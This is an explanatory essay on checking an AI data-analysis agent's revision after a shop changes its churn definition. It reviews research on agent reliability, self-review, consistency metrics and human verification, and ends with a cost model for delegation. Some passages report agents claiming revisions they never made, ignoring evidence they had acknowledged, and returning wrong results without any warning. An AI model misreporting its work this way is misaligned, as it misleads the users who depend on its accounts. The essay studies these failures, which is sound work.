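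Zhou and colleagues also explain that repair is difficult because symptoms often appear several steps after the mistake, and a fix that works for one dataset may not suit another. They list four unsolved problems, including agents that fail to ask for clarification and the lack of a shared collection of errors and repairs. Because their paper is a survey, it doesn't measure how much a harness with all five stages would improve results or what it would cost.

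There are results for individual systems, however. *Fail Loudly* (2026) presents RADAR, a harness that records where each piece of data came from and how much of the source the agent looked at. When a step conflicts with what the agent observed, RADAR prompts the agent to revise. Across three benchmarks, it had 28.6% fewer observed silent errors than DS-STAR, another data agent. On one of these benchmarks, it also cost less than the strongest competing system. RADAR can only find conflicts with evidence it has, so it might miss the old labels if nothing in the run showed which definition they used.

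### Can the agent check its own revision?

An agent can safely do much of the mechanical work of checking. The user can ask it to count the customers with no purchase since 1 May and show the query, then read both the query and the answer. Asking "did you update everything?" is much less useful, since agents sometimes claim revisions they haven't made.

Studies of agents reviewing their own work are discouraging. In Chen and Arifuzzaman's experiment, the final check and retry accounted for only about 6% of the improvement in Haiku's score. Most of the rest came from planning beforehand and from accepting answers with minor formatting mistakes. The final check looked only at the submitted answer and the format of the files and didn't run any new code on the data, so a check that recounted from the data might have done better.

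*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines long runs with errors, including runs outside data analysis. In 68 of them, or 72%, the agent had evidence against its mistaken belief or action before the problem became visible. It acted on that evidence in only 7, and in another 19 it acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. Agents replanned or tried something else in 34 runs, but they never completely removed the wrong information that had caused the problem. These seem to be runs that failed, so the figures leave out cases where an agent corrected itself. Even so, they are a good reason for the user to delete the old label file instead of just asking the agent to reconsider.

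A separate reviewer may do better. *AdaPRA* (2026) uses one instructed to trust none of the agent's claims and to recalculate accuracy from the saved predictions. At the shop, recalculating accuracy alone would give the same wrong score because it would still use the old labels, so the reviewer would first have to rebuild the labels from the orders.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models saw two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with an added flaw such as leakage, and chose the sounder one. They answered twice, with the order swapped the second time. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right both times in 78% to 79% of cases, while guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right both times in 43%, and many of its errors came from changing its answer after the swap. Checking the shop's revision is probably harder, because the reviewer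 has no sound version to compare it with.

For the shop, a sensible approach is to open a new session and have the agent calculate the churn rate from the final definition and the raw orders, without the revised code, the saved files or the first agent's summary. If it gets 42%, the two results conflict and the user can look for the reason. Agreement would be weaker evidence, especially if both sessions use the same model, because they could misread the request in the same way. None of these studies compared a new session of the same model with a different model as the reviewer.

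### What the checks can't settle

The checks show whether the agent applied the 60-day definition correctly and kept the rest of the analysis intact, but they don't detect errors that were already in the original analysis. If the original counted refunds as purchases, the revised version will too, and comparing the unaffected outputs will show no difference.

Even a comparison with a trusted answer is an imperfect check. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which compares agents' analyses with published biomedical studies, warns that a wrong analysis can produce the right result and that a reasonable alternative analysis can produce a different one. For example, two mistakes in the shop analysis could cancel out and leave the rate at 42%.

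The checks also don't show whether 60 days is a good definition. To help judge that, the user could look in the order history for everyone who went 60 days without a purchase in earlier years and count how many came back in the following months. If 40% did, the definition would count many customers as lost who were only slow to return. Whether that matters depends on what the shop does with the list. A reminder email to someone who would have come back anyway costs almost nothing, but a large discount could cost more than it brings in.

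## Deciding how far to rely on the agent

Running all six checks after every revision would use up much of the time the agent saves, so the shop's user has to decide which revisions need them. The agent's record on first versions is a poor guide, because all 17 systems in the matched software tests described earlier did worse when something changed. An average success rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed or whether they were predictable.

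### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each get 70% of the shop's revisions right. The first always succeeds with new filters and date ranges, and always fails when a change affects saved files. The second has a 70% chance of getting any given revision right, and when it fails, it would often succeed if it tried again. The shop can rely on the first agent more, because its staff know which revisions to do by hand.

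*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates average success from consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These four qualities come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper measures them with twelve metrics, only a few of which matter much for a revised analysis.

Outcome consistency comes from running the same task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then for each task

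outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. Over many runs, the shop's first agent would score 1 and the second 0.16. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The two agents also need different checks. Repeating a revision would often expose the second agent's mistakes, because the results would differ, but the first agent would produce the same wrong number again.

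Prompt robustness is an agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues also test agents by making tools fail and changing details such as date formats. The right answer stays the same in all of these tests, whereas a changed requirement alters it. A robust agent could still be bad at revising its work, so the retention rate from matched runs is closer to what the shop needs to know.

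To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. If the second agent said "70%" after every revision, its calibration would be perfect, but its discrimination would be 0.5, the same as guessing, and its ratings wouldn't help the user decide which revisions to check.

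Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results, for example, when it overwrites the shop's only copy of the orders. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging it with the other scores could hide a rare disaster.

### Reliability as agents improved

The study tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. It used the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as searching the web and reading files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Agents attempted each task five times.

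Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online results page, lists the scores. These are the least and most accurate of the 15 agents:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
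| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The better agent solved nearly five times as many tasks, and its stated confidence was much closer to its real success rate. But that confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. The best discrimination score among the 15 agents was 0.75, from one with 74.6% accuracy. Even at that level, an agent's stated confidence helps a user choose what to check first but doesn't justify skipping the rest.

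The finding that reliability improved only a little depends partly on how the team combines the scores. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 on it, which left little room for improvement. An early version of the outcome-consistency formula also gave a task zero if its five runs disagreed at all. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported for that metric in *New Paper* is therefore too low, and the corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

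Neither benchmark changes the requirements partway through, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The results are better evidence that accuracy and reliability can differ than of how reliable current data agents are.

When a data-analysis agent fails less often, a larger share of its remaining failures can be hard to notice. Across the 1,054 tasks in *Fail Loudly*, the agent DS-STAR gave a wrong answer without warning 405 times and failed to deliver an answer 84 times. RADAR, the harness with extra checks during the run, reduced these to 289 and 24, but the share of failures that came without warning rose from 83% to 92%. A user who judged RADAR by how often it visibly failed would trust it too much.

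### Nesta's tests of Claude as an analyst

Nesta, a UK research and innovation foundation, turned its team's past analyses into a private benchmark. Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes a task in which the agent combines messy administrative spreadsheets into one dataset. Every run succeeded when the figures were comparable throughout. In a second version, the reporting method had changed partway through the series, and success depended on how much the prompt explained.

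| What the prompt explained | Runs that produced a comparable series |
|---|---|
| Deal with any changes in reporting and method as appropriate | none |
| The method changed in a particular year, so adjust as appropriate | about 20% |
| Exactly how the definition changed | all |

With the first prompt, every run returned a tidy dataset that was wrong and gave no hint of doubt.

In this case the data changed, not what the user wanted, but the work required was similar because the agent had to stop treating old and new figures as if they meant the same thing. The shop's message "use 60 days" is like the third prompt for the labels, but closer to the first for the features' cut-off date, which it never mentions. Nesta's result is therefore a good reason for users to spell out the consequences of a change when they know them, though it comes from a single dataset and Nesta doesn't say how many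 runs it made.

When Nesta asked agents for a classification model and told them how it would score the result, they also beat the human benchmark every time. They succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time on open-ended matching and cleaning problems that needed outside knowledge. Nesta first ran the tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no difference when it repeated them with Fable 5.

Nesta's analysts had earlier used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time, and concluded that the data violated its core assumptions. No agent run reached that conclusion, even when its estimates nearly matched the analysts', so no number of repeat runs would have exposed the failure. The agents' modelling choices also moved the main estimate by as much as 100%.

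Nesta now gives agents the building work, such as joining datasets, training models towards a stated target and carrying out a written analysis plan. Its analysts explore the data, choose the methods and write the plan. Agents also review code against the plan and try to reproduce the analysts' results, so a person can investigate any mismatch. At the shop, the user would decide what churn means and which parts of the work depend on that definition, and the agent would rebuild those parts.

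This division works only if someone recognizes which tasks need judgement. Nesta's two spreadsheet tasks began with the same request, and only someone who knew about the reporting change could have told that one was risky.

### How people review an agent's work

Most researchers seem to check AI-written code lightly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzes 506 survey accounts in which researchers described a recent task and how they had judged the result.

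| Check | Share of accounts (%) |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8 |
| Inspected the output | 22.5 |
| Read the code | 19.4 |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5 |
| Used automated tests | 2.8 |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0 |

Running the code is the most common check, but the shop's faulty revision would pass it. Comparing with an earlier result would have a good chance of catching the old labels, but few people mentioned it. They may have done more checks than they wrote down. Most were also using ChatGPT, often for small pieces of code, so people reviewing a full analysis made by an agent may behave differently.

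O'Brien and colleagues also asked how confident people were in their own evaluation. That confidence wasn't reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It rose with their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). The survey didn't measure whether the code was correct, so it can't show that the confidence was misplaced. But a colleague who says "I checked it and I'm sure" may mostly be expressing trust in the agent, so it's worth asking how they checked.

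People can be more careful with their own data. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on images of tissue. All ten went back to the images to judge its work. When they rated how willing they would be to use a result from a given stage of the work without looking at it, 73 of their 100 ratings were the lowest possible.

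One expert suspected that the agent had removed background signal badly, but compared its result with the raw image and an earlier version of their own and found that the agent was right. Another saw unusually large cells and attributed them to the tissue, but the agent had caused them by choosing an unsuitable method. The same expert later listed large cells as a reason to doubt a result. Experts can therefore see a sign of an error and explain it away, much as the shop's user might decide that a 30% churn rate "sounds about right".

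Good checks also take time to set up. After the first failed attempt, the biologist who misjudged the large cells waited 24 minutes for a working view of the data in a familiar program.

Omissions can be harder for readers to notice than contradictions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people who read a model's written reasoning, though not about data analysis. They missed an omission while still strongly trusting or agreeing with the model in 35% to 42% of cases, compared with 11% to 14% for contradictions. A partial revision is an omission, since everything the agent mentions may be true.

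Users can also trust an agent's numbers more than they should because it appears to follow instructions. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports that beginners who made charts with ChatGPT trusted it partly because it seemed to do what they asked. Their charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, and the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data. The shop's report also seems to do what was asked, because its first line says "60 days", but the rate beside it is the old one.

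Warnings about possible mistakes can help users. *MUSE* (2026) describes a system that monitors data-science agents and lets users steer them. Participants succeeded in 90% of tasks with it and in 50% with a version that gave no explicit warnings. They were also more confident with MUSE. A third version also reached 90%, so the gain isn't unique to MUSE. But participants mostly acted on warnings that came with an obvious fix, and often left those about the meaning of the data unresolved. The agents' most common mistake was an unverified assumption about how the data were organized.

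A second AI tool doesn't necessarily make people better reviewers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social-science results and find coding errors. Teams reproduced the results 94% of the time without AI, 91% with ChatGPT's help, and 37% when ChatGPT led the work. The teams without AI found significantly more of the major errors. The trial took place in 2024, so current agents would probably do much better, and people had produced the analyses being checked. Even so, it shows that people can notice fewer errors when AI helps them with a task.

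### Large tasks with strong feedback

In *Data Science in the Age of AI*, Linacre (2026) gives a much more favourable account. He has been a data scientist for over a decade and says he barely wrote a line of code in the past year. His rule is to delegate larger tasks when the agent can better check whether it is on the right track.

His main project is Splink, a program that finds records referring to the same person or thing. An agent spent an hour looking for ways to speed it up and made its Python part 25% faster by adding 15 lines. An agent also updated examples from version 4 to version 5, which he estimates would have taken him over a week. With fewer than ten prompts, an agent produced an experimental version that runs in a web browser, which he thinks would have been at least a month's work.

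These are one expert's estimates for projects he chose to write about, and he knows Splink well enough to recognize a bad result. In the first two jobs, the agent could also check its work by confirming that the results stayed the same, but that wouldn't work for a new definition of churn, which should change the results.

The shop can create similar feedback, though, by giving the agent two of the tests described earlier: running the new code at 90 days and comparing the 60-day labels with a separate count. If both tests are in place before the agent starts, the user could reasonably hand over the whole revision. If not, it would be safer to ask for the labels first and inspect them before the agent retrains the model.

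### The cost of 100 revisions

Suppose a company expects 100 revisions like the shop's. Delegating each one saves 3 hours of an analyst's time, and checking it takes 1 hour. The agent gets 30 revisions wrong. The checks catch 24 of these, and each caught failure takes 4 hours to diagnose and repair. Before counting the harm from undetected errors, the company saves

(100 × 3) − (100 × 1) − (24 × 4) = 104 hours

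Six errors remain. Delegation pays only if each of them costs less than 104 / 6, or about 17 hours, on average. The answer depends heavily on how many failures the checks catch:

| Failures caught | Undetected errors | Hours saved before their cost | Break-even cost of each undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 30 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 50% | 15 | 140 | 9.3 hours |
| 80% | 6 | 104 | 17.3 hours |
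| 90% | 3 | 92 | 30.7 hours |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | no limit |

The third column falls as the checks improve, because staff record the time they spend repairing failures, and they only repair the ones they detect. A company that looked only at recorded hours would conclude that it should stop checking.

A check that catches half the failures is never the best choice here. If an undetected error wastes less than 10 hours, skipping the check saves more time, and if it wastes more than that, doing the work by hand does. If the check catches 80% of them, checking is the best option when an undetected error wastes between about 8 and 17 hours.

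The company won't know its detection rate exactly. If it planted 30 known faults and its checks caught 24, the 95% confidence interval would run from 63% to 90%, and the break-even time per undetected error would range from about 11 to 32 hours. The failure rate also matters, and it should be measured on revisions rather than first analyses. If the agent failed 50 times instead of 30, with 80% detection, the company would save only 40 hours and leave ten errors undetected. The break-even time would drop to 4 hours per error.

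This comparison leaves out the mistakes that analysts make when they revise by hand. Even studies from leading journals contained the errors that Brodeur and colleagues' teams looked for. If the company's analysts would leave three undetected errors in 100 revisions, delegation would add only three more, and the break-even figure would double to about 35 hours.

### Exploring and publishing

An undetected error costs little when an analyst is exploring. If the shop's user wants a rough idea of whether churn is worse in Germany or Sweden, a wrong answer might waste 2 hours before someone notices. A wrong churn rate in a published report could cost 80 hours, with a correction to issue and decisions to revisit. These are the hours saved over 100 revisions, after subtracting the cost of undetected errors:

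| Failures caught | Exploratory work | Published statistic |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 240 | −2,100 |
| 80% | 92 | −376 |
| 90% | 86 | −148 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 |

For exploration, the company does best with almost no checking, as long as nobody later copies an unchecked figure into a report. For published statistics, it would have to catch about 96.5% of failures to break even, which would leave roughly one undetected error in 100 revisions.

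Averages are least reliable for the published work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If five of the six undetected errors each lost the company 1 hour and the sixth lost it 200, the average loss would be about 34 hours, twice the break-even level. The company could see several small errors in a row and conclude that delegation was saving time.

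The user can also set a different standard for each output of the same revision. If the shop plans to publish only the churn rate, someone can recalculate it from the orders and have a second person compare the result with the report. That takes a few minutes and would catch most errors in the published number. The shop can leave checking the retrained model until it wants to use the predictions.
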